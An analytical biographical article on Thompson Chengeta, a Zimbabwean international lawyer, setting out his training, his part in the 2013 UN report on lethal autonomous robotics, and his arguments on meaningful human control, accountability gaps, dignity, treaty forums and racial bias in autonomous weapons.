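# Thompson Chengeta: legal training, research and advisory work on autonomous weapons

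## Where did Chengeta train, and how did he come to study autonomous weapons?

Thompson Chengeta is a Zimbabwean international lawyer who studies weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. He is Professor of International Law and AI Technologies at Liverpool John Moores University in England, according to his 2026 article with Gift Manyatera in the Midlands State University Law Review. As a boy he herded cattle barefoot in the villages around Shurugwi, in central Zimbabwe, according to Dauramanzi's Zimbabwean newspaper report, *Zim man gets top UN role*.

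Chengeta came to autonomous weapons through his research on drones. His 2011 master's dissertation was about American drone strikes, in which a person far away decides to fire. Within two years he was helping to write a UN report on weapons that would fire without a human decision.

### The weapons and the law that applies to them

An autonomous weapon system (AWS), or "killer robot", is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy, an unmanned aircraft that detects and destroys radar transmitters, comes close to this definition. Its operators decide to launch it, but nobody chooses which radar it hits. With an ordinary armed drone, by contrast, an operator watches the target on a screen and gives the order to fire.

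Much of the vocabulary comes from the UN report that Chengeta worked on, Heyns (2013), *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. Christof Heyns, a South African professor of human rights law, treated autonomy as a matter of degree. A drone has a human "in the loop", who decides each time whether to fire. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts by itself while a supervisor watches and can override it. With a fully autonomous weapon, people are "out of the loop" and only program its goals and switch it on or off. Heyns doubted that supervision would be effective in practice, because a machine may complete its calculation in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no access to the information behind it. The boundaries between these categories are hard to fix. Heyns listed the Harpy among weapons with some autonomy, and in the same paragraph said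 that nobody had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy.

Those who want new rules mostly ask for *meaningful human control*, a requirement that a person keep real control over decisions to use force. Heyns (2017) explained that this control is at stake. Earlier revolutions in weaponry increased range and firepower, but the person who launched the weapon still decided when to use force and against whom. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude a supervisor who approves a machine's choices without the time or information to question them.

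Most of the argument rests on two bodies of law. International humanitarian law, also called *jus in bello*, governs how armed conflict is fought. International human rights law sets out what states owe to individuals, and it applies in peacetime and, alongside humanitarian law, in war. In war, a soldier may generally shoot an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, whereas under human rights law a police officer may kill only as a last resort to protect life. In *The Right to Life and the International Law Framework*, a 2016 article on drones, Chengeta and his co-authors, including Heyns and Akande, trace this difference to the idea that war is an exception. They warn that if war becomes normal, its weaker protection of life may come to look like the default. They add a third body of law, *jus ad bellum*, which governs when a state may use force against another state. A strike is lawful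 only if it satisfies each of the three that applies to it.

Which body of law takes priority depends partly on where states meet. They began discussing autonomous weapons in the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. Chengeta and Manyatera recount in the Midlands State University Law Review that some states quickly argued for moving the discussion to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons such as incendiaries. The CCW's mandate covers armed conflict, and humanitarian law is the natural standard there. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so through a Group of Governmental Experts.

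### His degrees

Chengeta earned his first law degree, an LLB, at Midlands State University in Zimbabwe. He has credited much of his education to moot courts, in which law students argue an invented case before a panel of judges. In the Centre for Human Rights' *Conversation with Dr Thompson Chengeta*, a summary of his May 2020 online talk, he described himself as a "product of multiple moot court competitions". These included the Jessup competition (where he reached the final rounds in Washington), the Jean-Pictet competition on humanitarian law, and the African Human Rights Moot Court Competition, which Heyns had started in 1992.

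He then took an LLM in Human Rights and Democratisation in Africa at the University of Pretoria. In *Christof Heyns In Memoriam* (2021), the Centre for Human Rights credits Heyns with initiating that programme too, so Chengeta was working within institutions Heyns had built before there is any record of the two men working together. According to the university's repository record, Gus Waschefort supervised Chengeta's dissertation, and Chengeta prepared it at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. This supports his later biographies, which mention experience at the court without giving details.

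In that dissertation, *Are U.S drone targeted killings within the confines of the law?* (2011), Chengeta attacked the "PlayStation mentality" of drone warfare. He wrote that young operators raised on video games now kill real people with joysticks, far from the human consequences. He asked whether this distance would make killing more attractive than capture and raise the number of civilian deaths that commanders found acceptable. Heyns took the concern further in 2013, writing that autonomous weapons would remove people from the decision to kill as well as from the battlefield.

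Chengeta stayed at Pretoria for his doctorate (LLD), under Heyns's supervision. The law faculty confirmed the supervision in April 2018, when it publicised an opinion piece by Chengeta (2018), *South Africa should lead effort to ban slaughterbots*, and the Centre for Human Rights also lists him as one of Heyns's doctoral candidates. His thesis, Chengeta (2015), *The challenges of increased autonomy in weapon systems*, argues that autonomous weapons without meaningful human control are unacceptable in international law. The repository labels it a "mini-dissertation", but the same record gives the degree as an LLD.

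Chengeta took a second LLM at Harvard Law School, apparently after his doctorate, which is an unusual order. The evidence for this order is slight. ICRAC's *Thompson Chengeta*, a profile by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gives him a Harvard email address of the form "llm16", which suggests the class of 2016. The subject of his Harvard thesis is better documented. E-IR's *Author profile*, on an international relations website, describes the thesis as a study of the elements that define human control over autonomous weapons, and HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, gives much the same account.

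HCSS also writes that Chengeta "read for a Masters in AI Ethics and Society" at the University of Cambridge, meaning that he studied for the degree, but does not say that he completed it. In the May 2026 article, Chengeta lists his LLB, two LLMs and LLD, but no Cambridge degree. This omission is weak evidence because he may have written the list some years before publication. He and Manyatera refer to a December 2021 meeting as recent, although the list appears beside his present job title. It is safe to say that he studied at Cambridge, but the award of the degree remains unconfirmed.

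### The 2013 report to the Human Rights Council

Heyns was the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions from 2010 to 2016. A special rapporteur is an independent expert who investigates a subject and reports to the Human Rights Council. Heyns reported on autonomous weapons in April 2013 and on armed drones that October. Chengeta, a recent graduate who had written his dissertation on drone killings, was an obvious person to ask for help.

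In the first footnote of the April report (UN document A/HRC/23/47), Heyns thanked Tess Borden, Chengeta, Jiou Park and Jeff Dahlberg for their assistance "in writing this report". The evidence for Chengeta's part in it therefore doesn't come only from his biographies. ICRAC's wording, that he "participated in the research and drafting", fits the footnote well. HCSS describes his role a little more grandly, listing him among "the experts that researched and drafted" the report, though he had not yet finished his doctorate and Heyns called the help "assistance". The footnote doesn't link any of the four to particular passages, so the arguments are best treated as Heyns's own.

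Heyns thought autonomous weapons might comply with the law in some settings. He took seriously the argument by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and others that machines might behave better than soldiers. A robot does not act from panic or revenge, can hold its fire until someone shoots at it, and can record what it did. But Heyns pointed to two rules of humanitarian law that require judgement. The rule of *distinction* forbids attacks on civilians and requires an attacker to recognise, for example, that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. *Proportionality* requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage, and the value of a target changes from moment to moment. A weapon that only returns fire on a conventional battlefield might comply, but one that has to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.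 Heyns expected compliance to be even harder outside armed conflict, because human rights law sets stricter conditions for killing.

He was also concerned with the decision to go to war. Leaders hesitate partly because their own soldiers may die, and they would hesitate less if they could send machines instead. Even if each war then killed fewer people, more wars could mean more deaths in total.

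Heyns considered who could be held responsible for harm caused by an autonomous weapon. A commander is answerable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known of them and failed to act, but few commanders may understand a weapon's programming well enough for that test to be fair. Victims might sue the manufacturer, but they would have to do so in a foreign country, often without money, and over a product that no single engineer fully understands. Lawyers call it an accountability gap when a weapon causes unlawful harm and nobody can be held legally responsible. Heyns thought a weapon that creates such a gap should count as unlawful. He also suggested ways to close the gap, including assigning responsibility in advance and splitting it between several people. Chengeta later rejected splitting responsibility in his thesis.

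The objection that Heyns called overriding is that it might be wrong to let a machine determine who dies, enemy fighters included, even if autonomous weapons obeyed humanitarian law and saved lives on average. Machines "lack morality and mortality", he wrote, and so should not have power over human life. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion, which puts the burden of proof on states that want to deploy such weapons and asks them to justify specific uses. If the objection is sound, no proof could be enough. Heyns left the matter open and asked for time.

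He asked the Human Rights Council to call for national moratoria, under which each state would at least stop testing, making, acquiring, transferring and using the weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. The list omits research, although he says elsewhere in the report that arms treaties can restrict it. He wanted a panel of experts, from roboticists to philosophers, to publish its findings within a year. He also urged states to be more open about their reviews of whether new weapons are lawful, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires.

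States debated the report on 30 May 2013. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by Article 36, a campaigning organisation named after the same provision, records this as their first discussion of fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. *In Memoriam, Christof Heyns*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, calls Heyns the first to bring formal international attention to the subject. Heyns, however, pointed out that his predecessor had examined such weapons in a 2010 UN report and had already asked for an expert group. States took the subject up only in 2013 and have been discussing it ever since.

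### Early posts and the moot court

Chengeta's first academic posts were at his two African universities. By the time of the 2016 drone article, he was a researcher at Pretoria's Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa, which Heyns had helped to found, and a law lecturer at Midlands State. He later held a fellowship at the University of Johannesburg with the South African Research Chair in International Law. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Thompson Chengeta* records that he was a research visitor there in Hilary Term, the first months of 2018. By May 2020 he had moved to the University of Southampton.

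During these years he also wrote the cases for the Nelson Mandela World Human Rights Moot Court Competition, which began at Pretoria in 2009 and moved to the UN's Geneva headquarters in 2014. The Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa dates this work from 2012 in a May 2020 profile. According to the summary of his online talk, from the same month, he had been the official author since 2010. The later date is safer, because the summary is labelled non-literal and he had not yet completed his first master's degree in 2010.

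Experts at the Centre for Human Rights and its partners choose about four legal issues, and Chengeta turns them into a story that gives both sides something to argue. The draft goes back to the experts until they all agree. Unlike people who write regional moots, he also has to invent a court, because no world court of human rights exists. He borrows its rules from the African, European and Inter-American courts. When students write in to ask about apparent gaps in the facts, he usually replies that this is for the parties to argue.

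Heyns was closely involved. According to *Christof and mooting*, a chapter Chengeta wrote with Viljoen, Kgomosotho and others, he and Heyns had neighbouring offices and would argue over the case all day. Heyns also joined email discussions that younger members of the team sometimes started at one in the morning. In 2014 the team debated how far to press religious and cultural controversies in the story of Kopjestan, an imaginary country, given that diplomats in Geneva would be watching. Heyns argued for going gradually.

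The competition's 2020 case dealt with artificial intelligence, and in his talk that May, Chengeta asked the students whether a robot's use of lethal force violates the right to life.

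## What did his doctoral work argue, and how well does it hold?

In his 2015 thesis, *The challenges of increased autonomy in weapon systems*, Chengeta argues against autonomous weapons in policing as well as war. His strongest argument is about accountability, though it works better for criminal punishment than for compensation. His claim that such machines may not be weapons at all is the weakest.

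Unless Chengeta says otherwise, "AWS" in his thesis means only systems without meaningful human control, which excludes a drone whose pilot decides when to fire. He accepts that AWS have the advantages Heyns described, and adds that they can do dangerous work in place of soldiers and will not wilfully commit crimes. That last advantage also creates the accountability problem, because a court cannot convict a machine that has no will.

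The scope of the thesis depends on what counts as control. Chengeta wrote a 58-page article on this question, *Defining the Emerging Notion of "Meaningful Human Control" in Weapon Systems* (2017). In *Are Autonomous Weapon Systems the Subject of Article 36* (2017), he sets a strict test, under which there is no meaningful control if a machine decides to kill with "no human being giving consideration in real time". An officer who activates an AWS in the morning would therefore not control what it shoots in the afternoon, however well she understands it. States have not agreed on this test or any other. *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*, published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at West Point, concludes that the phrase does not yet provide a clear and enforceable standard.

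### Weapon or combatant?

The Article 36 review covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Chengeta suggested in his thesis that autonomous weapon systems may not be weapons in the strict sense, and warned against accepting "robot combatants".

He developed the idea in the Article 36 article, where he collected definitions of a weapon from Australia, Belgium, Norway and the American armed services. He noticed that they generally describe a weapon as something that somebody "uses" or "employs", and inferred that a weapon must have a human user who controls it. Without that user, the machine chooses whom to kill, which only combatants have done until now. The philosopher Patrick Lin had asked at what point a soldier with robotic parts becomes a weapon, and Chengeta reversed the question to ask at what point a robot stops being a weapon.

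Chengeta accused those who defend autonomous weapons of inconsistency, because they call the machines weapons but defend them by arguing that they could tell civilians from fighters and weigh proportionality. The main legal questions about a weapon such as a rifle are whether it is indiscriminate by nature and whether it causes unnecessary suffering, while the rules of distinction and proportionality bind the person who fires it. He reasoned that if a machine is to follow a combatant's rules, it must qualify as a combatant, and that the law reserves that role for humans of sound mind and legal age who can take responsibility. Being able to obey the rules is not enough, since armies may not recruit child soldiers, even those who may be able to comply with the laws of war.

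The comparison with child soldiers is a good one, but the argument about definitions is less convincing. Someone who switches on an AWS and leaves it to guard a bridge has used it, in the ordinary sense of the word. Article 36 also requires reviewers to consider the whole Protocol and "any other rule of international law", which includes distinction and proportionality. A reviewer can ask about these without treating the machine as a combatant. In a position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) classes AWS as weapons under humanitarian law. In practice, the argument is also dangerous, because if AWS were not weapons, a state could claim that it need not review them.

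Chengeta wrote in the article that a device which isn't a weapon should not go through Article 36 review, yet in the thesis he applied the review to AWS and concluded that they failed it. The most charitable reading is that he was arguing in the alternative that AWS are not weapons and that, if they are, they are unlawful. He later turned to the limits of the review in *Ethical standards as gap-fillers in the legal governance of autonomous weapon systems* (2022), where he asked whether a "sinister weapon" using AI could pass the review unless states also applied ethical standards.

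He also answered Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, who had argued that autonomy has no direct bearing on whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, because that depends on the munition. Chengeta replied that reviewers should treat the machine and its munitions as a "complex whole". Schmitt seems right about suffering, since a bullet makes the same wound whether a person or a machine aimed it. Chengeta has a better case on indiscriminate weapons, because a system whose software cannot direct its fire at a specific lawful target is indiscriminate even if its bullets are lawful.

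### Rules written for people

The thesis then assesses AWS against the rules on how to fight, including distinction, proportionality and precaution. Precaution shows the difficulty best. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. A soldier at a roadblock may lower his rifle when he sees a child in the back of a car, but for an AWS to do the same in 2015, a programmer would have had to anticipate the child's presence.

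Chengeta found the same problem in policing. The UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms make killing a last resort and normally require officers to identify themselves and give a warning before firing. He argued that most of these rules require human judgement, which machines are incapable of.

Part of this argument depended on the technology of the time. Chengeta wrote that the terms of humanitarian law are so imprecise, and the technology so limited, that it was "impossible" to translate them into computer programs. That claim is much weaker now, because he assumed that engineers would have to write out a definition of "civilian" or "excessive harm" line by line. Today's systems learn from examples, and language models routinely apply loosely worded standards to facts that nobody anticipated. The technical question in 2026 is how reliable a particular system is, especially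 against an enemy trying to fool it.

His 2016 statement that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist" is also out of date, at least on the usual definition of AWS. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) has a chapter on how armed forces already use them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) attributes their spread among major powers partly to recent breakthroughs in AI.

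Better software would not resolve every objection, however. The ICRC objects that an AWS strikes when its surroundings match a general target profile, so the user cannot know in advance whom or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. This would be true even of a very accurate weapon. Chengeta also argued that these rules are addressed to people, a legal point that does not depend on technology. The ICRC likewise holds that humanitarian law requires people to make assessments specific to the context. If that is correct, a machine that always reached the right answer would still not satisfy the law, because no person would have made the assessment.

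### Dignity and ubuntu

Chengeta called dignity the "mother right" from which all other rights come, and concluded that autonomous weapons violate it. The following year, in *Dignity, ubuntu, humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, he gave this claim an African foundation. *Ubuntu* is a Nguni word for humanity, or the quality of being a person among other people; the Shona equivalent is *hunhu*. He traced its use as a political philosophy to Zimbabwe's independence struggle, when some people used it for a humanism they thought white people lacked. By 1980 it had come to include everyone. In a book that year, the Zimbabwean writer J. W. T. Samkange said that a person affirms his own humanity by recognising the humanity of others, and that anyone who must choose between wealth and another person's life should choose the life.

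Chengeta then equated ubuntu with the "humanity" that already appears in the law of war. The best-known example is the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" in cases that treaties don't cover. He could therefore present ubuntu as part of a legal argument, and he urged African states, few of which had taken part in most of the UN meetings, to make that argument there.

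Chengeta's main argument is that a person about to kill usually thinks about it first, which honours the victim's dignity even if the killer goes on to do wrong, and that a machine cannot do this. He borrowed a comparison from other writers on military ethics, who liken an autonomous weapon to a mousetrap. The trap kills anything heavy enough that touches the bait, which is acceptable for a mouse but not for a human being. Under ubuntu, an enemy remains a person, and nobody may treat him as vermin.

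This argument would also count against ordinary artillery fire, which the law permits even though the crew fires at coordinates on a map without thinking about any individual there. Chengeta could reply that the crew at least decides on a particular attack at the time it happens. But the officer who activates an AWS also makes a decision, though a vaguer and earlier one, so Chengeta needs to explain when a decision is too vague or too early.

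His main legal precedent also does not fully support his argument. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would be using the passengers as a mere means to save others. Chengeta took this to show that dignity can prevail even when a killing would save lives. But the court did not object to shooting down a plane with only the attackers aboard, and enemy combatants resemble the attackers more than the passengers.

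He was more persuasive in answering the charge that dignity and humanity are too vague to apply. He pointed out that liberty and equality are also vague, yet judges apply them regularly. His reply to a critic named Evans, who had suggested that an inhuman weapon might be more humane than a soldier, was weaker. Chengeta answered that once someone calls a weapon inhuman, "the game is over", but this only plays on two meanings of the word. The article is also careless with history in places. He writes that Russia defeated the Japanese fleet at Tsushima in 1905, when Japan won.

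Chengeta wrote that autonomous weapons might still be an affront to dignity even if they could reliably use force against legitimate targets, so this objection does not depend on what machines could do in 2015.

### Who answers for a killing at a checkpoint?

Chengeta's accountability argument starts from victims' right to a remedy under international law, which he takes to include the prosecution of those responsible. In his thesis and a separate article, *Accountability Gap* (2016), he argued that an accountability gap would threaten this right.

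Suppose an army places an autonomous weapon at a checkpoint during an armed conflict. A lieutenant activates it at dawn. At noon a car fails to slow down, the software classifies it as a suicide attack, and the weapon kills a family of four. The weapon had passed its tests, and nobody intended to kill the family.

**Individual responsibility.** The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians. In general, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The lieutenant did neither. The machine picked the target, but it has no intent in the legal sense and no court can try it. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) locates the accountability gap in the difficulty of attributing war crimes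 to people who have little or no control over the targeting.

Heyns had doubted that a commander could fairly be expected to know what an AWS would do. A more basic obstacle is that command responsibility would make the lieutenant's colonel liable for what he knew or should have known only if a subordinate under his effective control had committed a crime. The lieutenant has committed none, and the machine cannot commit one. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which Chengeta cites, describes obstacles of this kind in criminal and civil law.

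Some lawyers have proposed adapting the doctrine of command responsibility so that whoever deploys an autonomous weapon counts as its commander. Chengeta called this "faulty and unworkable". His objection to robot combatants helps explain why, since the proposal would treat the machine as a soldier. A colonel who learns that a soldier has killed civilians can have him court-martialled, but there would be no point in court-martialling a machine.

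The International Criminal Court cannot try companies, so the family's relatives would have to sue the manufacturer in a national court. In a product liability case, they would typically have to show that the weapon was defective and that the defect caused the deaths. A weapon that passed its tests and met the army's specifications might not count as defective in law. American military contractors have a further defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. If the relatives won, they would receive compensation, but the lawsuit would not send anyone to prison.

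**State responsibility.** A state must make reparation for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches its international obligations. Attribution is easy here because the army is an organ of the state. The relatives would still have to show a breach, and an honest and reasonable mistake about a target may not be one. Even if they showed one, they would have trouble finding a court, since foreign courts generally grant a state immunity for what its armed forces do in war. Chengeta discusses state responsibility among the forms of accountability that AWS make difficult. Compensation alone would not satisfy him, since he wrote in the ubuntu article that where there is a crime, humanity requires both prosecution of the perpetrator and a remedy for the victim.

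Heyns had suggested splitting responsibility, so that in this case the lieutenant, the colonel, the programmer, the manufacturer and the official who bought the weapon might each bear a share. Chengeta called this "faulty and unworkable" too. He is right about criminal law, where guilt depends on what each person did and knew. If none of the five meets the test for guilt individually, their shares of responsibility cannot be combined to convict any of them.

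Others have kept trying to divide responsibility. *Regulating a Game Changer* (2018) proposes a regime covering six people, from a senior political leader down to the operator, and would look for those who exercised authority over the weapon or over how it was integrated with its operator. This helps a prosecutor decide whom to investigate, but she would still have to prove a guilty mind. For compensation, however, Chengeta's rejection of divided responsibility is too sweeping, because national courts often divide liability among several wrongdoers.

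### Is there really a gap?

Many lawyers think there is no accountability gap. Schmitt argued in 2013 that a human must still program an AWS and decide to use it, and can be responsible for either. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. By that standard, a court could convict the colonel for putting the weapon on a busy road knowing that it often mistakes speeding cars for attackers. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (2019), McDougall accuses those who argue from the gap of "putting the cart before the horse". *Accountability*, a chapter in a Cambridge book on AWS and the law of armed conflict, also rejects the idea that autonomy would make the law ineffective.

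This reply narrows Chengeta's claim considerably but doesn't eliminate it. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read the Rome Statute as excluding recklessness, so the colonel might escape liability there. The reply also doesn't address the original case, in which everyone was careful.

But a careful human soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake at a checkpoint is not a war criminal either. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller uses this kind of comparison between human and AWS mistakes to object to the gap argument. If he is right, the gap already exists without AWS, though they might still widen it. Investigators can ask a soldier what he saw and judge whether his belief was reasonable, whereas the record of an AWS may show only how it classified the car. The same mistake could also recur in every copy of the weapon.

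Part of the gap comes from Chengeta's definition. He confined his argument to weapons that nobody meaningfully controls, so it is unsurprising that nobody is responsible for them. A government can reply that its weapon is under control and that the thesis doesn't apply. His argument therefore depends heavily on his strict requirement of human consideration in real time.

State responsibility does more to help a victim's family get redress than to help a prosecutor convict someone. Magdalena Pacholska, of the Asser Institute in The Hague, accepts that some military AI creates conceptual difficulties for individual responsibility, but finds that it raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility. States could go further and agree to pay compensation for every civilian their AWS wrongly kill, without proof of fault. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS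 in War*, proposes "imputed accountability", a new concept meant to connect the legality of a killing with the people culpable for it.

A no-fault rule would do much of what the relatives need and give states a reason to be careful, but it would not give Chengeta the prosecution he wants. The disagreement is therefore partly about what accountability is for. Oimann (2023) found that writers on the responsibility gap still disagree about whether it can be solved.

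### Would machines obey the law better?

The roboticist Arkin, whose case for AWS Heyns took seriously, opposes a ban because he sees a "moral imperative to use technology" to reduce human soldiers' atrocities and mistakes. Heller also expects AWS to target more accurately than people, partly because they would lack human cognitive biases. Chengeta had conceded in his thesis that AWS might save civilian lives.

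He replied to Arkin that much of Arkin's work assumes a human supervisor, and that supervision may "dwindle to nothing" once armies have the weapons. This prediction is plausible because a supervisor slows the weapon down and armies want speed. His other answers don't depend on the prediction. His example of the child soldier shows that competence alone does not entitle anyone to fight, and his argument from dignity holds even if the machine makes no mistakes.

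If an AWS would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, banning it means accepting additional deaths. Chengeta's answers don't account for those deaths, and he doesn't say how many would be too many. In 2015 he could avoid the question by doubting that the machines would ever be good enough, but it is harder to avoid now.

### The article on armed drones

Chengeta's other important work of this period concerns drones controlled by a human pilot. The 2016 article he wrote with Heyns, Dapo Akande and Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne treats the law on the use of force, humanitarian law and human rights law as separate tests, so a state acting in lawful self-defence can still violate either of the other two when it fires. A government may invite a foreign state to carry out strikes on its territory, but it cannot waive the rights of the people living there, because the foreign state owes its human rights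 obligations to them as individuals.

The article also examines the idea of a worldwide war against terrorist groups. Fighting with a non-state group counts as an armed conflict only if the group is organised and the violence is intense. Otherwise, the stricter rules of human rights law govern killings. Because those rules may apply, the article also considers whether a state must respect the right to life of someone it kills from the air in territory it doesn't control.

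Biographical notes credit Chengeta with drone research that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights used. In August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, and the committee opened an inquiry into the government's policy on such killings. It reported in May 2016, but the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* did not publish the final version of the article until that October. If the committee relied on the article for its report, it must have used an earlier draft, and all four authors would share the credit.

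## What did he work on at Southampton and Liverpool John Moores?

At Southampton, Chengeta studied violence delegated to AI as part of a European research project on armed drones. In his thesis he had mostly asked whether autonomous weapons could comply with the law. He now also asked whom they would kill and whether states were discussing them in the right forum. He became a professor at Liverpool John Moores in 2024, but he did the work described here before then, though one article appeared in 2026. He makes a strong case that the CCW cannot deal with police use of these weapons, but his proposed new grounds for outlawing a weapon are too broad as they stand.

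### DRONETHICS

Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, led the DRONETHICS project from 2018 to 2023 with a grant from the European Research Council. *Emergent Ethics of Drone Violence*, the project's final summary in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, defines drone violence as violence with an aerial, reusable weapon that is "radically remote from its user". The remoteness may be physical, as when a pilot sits on another continent, or come from handing functions to AI. The word "reusable" oddly excludes the Harpy, which destroys itself along with its target. The University of Southampton's *Emergent Ethics of Drone Violence* leaves both "aerial" and "reusable" out of its definition.

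Enemark started from the idea that drone violence is not always war, so the traditional principles of just war may be the wrong standard for judging it. He divided the project into seven work packages. One developed the theory, and four each treated drone violence differently: as war, as violent law enforcement, as violence devolved to AI, and as "tele-intimate" violence, in which an operator watches a person closely on a screen before killing him. Of the other two, one covered workshops and interviews, and the other covered administration and publicity.

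A researcher who joined the project in February 2019 led its work package on violence devolved to AI. CORDIS does not name this researcher, but it was almost certainly Chengeta. The Royal Australian Air Force's *A Code of Ethics for Drone Users* credits the project to Enemark, Clark and Chengeta. CORDIS credits the unnamed researcher with the team's only conference paper, and the only conference paper in its list of the project's publications is by Chengeta. If he was that researcher, he was working at Southampton more than a year before the May 2020 talk that places him there.

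The list has nine of his publications from 2020 to 2022, including a new version of the 2016 drone article. The unnamed researcher also submitted a book manuscript, but the list includes no book by Chengeta.

### The case for a treaty

In April 2020, E-IR published Chengeta's critique of the Canberra guiding principles, which a working group had proposed for the development and use of autonomous weapons. He saw "banphobia" among diplomats in Geneva, and argued that supporters of regulation, of human control and of a ban all seek the same thing. That is true on his own definition, since banning weapons that lack meaningful human control has the same effect as requiring that control. But a government that would accept rules on autonomous weapons so long as it could still use them is seeking something different.

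Chengeta explained the banphobia in *Autonomous Armed Drones and the Challenges to Multilateral Consensus on Value-Based Regulation*, a 2021 chapter for a book that Enemark edited. Campaigners had already won treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and some diplomats had come to suspect them of wanting to take away every weapon. He assumed that states needed a new binding treaty, referred readers to his conference paper for the reasons, and asked why states had not agreed on one.

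Chengeta attributes states' disagreement over autonomous weapons to conflicting interests, whereas diplomats usually blame the lack of shared definitions. Powerful states expect the weapons to be fast and to spare their own soldiers, while many weaker states remember that better-armed countries colonised them. He thinks these interests also influence which moral arguments a government finds convincing. For example, a state that is developing the weapons has a reason to favour the argument that machines would behave better than soldiers, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

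The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Chengeta, who took part in the talks, gives two examples from 2019. Most states wanted to make meaningful human control a guiding principle, but the United States objected, and the final report referred to "human–machine interaction" instead. An earlier draft also included a paragraph warning that autonomous weapons could worsen racial and gender discrimination. No state spoke against it, yet it was missing from the version delegates received the same evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, but the paragraph was not restored.

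Chengeta therefore hoped for a treaty from the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote and had adopted the nuclear weapons ban in 2017. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had asked what effect such a treaty would have if most of the states voting for it didn't possess the weapons. Chengeta answered that a treaty can put pressure even on states that reject it, and pointed out that President Obama restricted the use of landmines even though the United States had not joined the landmine treaty. This example is weaker than he suggests, because President Trump cancelled the policy in January 2020, as Chengeta reports earlier in the same chapter. Chengeta adds that a treaty's rules may in time become customary law, which binds every state. But a state that objects persistently while a custom is forming can usually escape it, and the states building autonomous weapons are the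 most likely to object.

### Race and the accountability gap

In a chapter for Chatham House's *Reclaiming Human Rights in a Changing World Order* (2022), Chengeta found no mention of racism, racial bias or racial discrimination in six reports on the CCW talks from 2014 to 2019. He wrote that diplomats discussed victims in general without saying who they were likely to be. He expected the victims to be people of colour in policing and civilians in the Muslim world in counterterrorism operations.

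He illustrates this with an invented city called Zura. Its police use autonomous weapons only in Doomlee, a poor district where most residents are people of colour, although scientists have warned that the machines are bad at identifying people with dark skin. Crime falls, and no officer dies on duty there. A grocer is pleased that the robberies have stopped. A teenager whose friend was killed by one of the machines says that nobody will believe race had anything to do with it, because machines "see no color". The police send a machine to a woman who calls for help against a violent partner, and she asks why rich districts get human officers.

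The example combines three problems. The machines misidentify people, they give the police an excuse, and the police send them only to Doomlee. Better cameras would fix only the misidentification.

Chengeta cites the 2020 report of the UN committee that monitors the international convention against racial discrimination. The committee criticised American police for racial profiling, brutality and excessive force against minorities. It described the discrimination as systemic and was concerned that those responsible did not face appropriate sanctions. Chengeta concludes that these victims already face an accountability gap. Some critics of his thesis had said that the gap exists without autonomous weapons. He now agrees in the case of police violence, but argues that the weapons would make the gap worse.

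The protests over George Floyd's murder in 2020 were so large partly because people could see a police officer, Derek Chauvin, killing him. Chengeta asks what would have happened if an autonomous weapon had killed Floyd. There would have been "no soul to damn" and no body to kick, a video would have shown no one making a choice, and officials could have called the killing a machine error.

But software can also make discrimination easier to prove. An investigator can run a program thousands of times on the same scene, changing only the colour of the person's skin, which is impossible with a police officer. This would help Floyd's family only if the police had to hand over the software and its records.

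**Moral distancing.** Chengeta also fears that the wider public would feel less responsible. He borrows the idea of "white fragility" from the sociologist Robin DiAngelo, who argues that white people protect their moral standing by treating racism as something only bad people do on purpose. With a machine, there would not even be a bad person to blame. DiAngelo's theory is hard to test, because a believer can take any denial as proof of fragility. Chengeta gets better support from the political scientist John Emery, who studied bugsplat and SKYNET, two American programs used in Iraq and Pakistan. Emery found that relying on calculations made killing easier to accept and let decision-makers avoid responsibility for it.

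The United States told the CCW's expert group that it would take practical steps to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", meaning force that harms people or objects its operators did not intend to target. Chengeta asks who these people would be. He also objects that humanitarian law requires armies to refrain from indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, not just to reduce them.

He goes too far when he writes that humanitarian law contains no idea of minimising such harm. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take feasible precautions to avoid incidental harm to civilians, "and in any event" to minimise it. An accident is also different from an indiscriminate attack. But his suspicion of the phrase is reasonable, because the American definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows, and so groups harm that may be unlawful with accidents.

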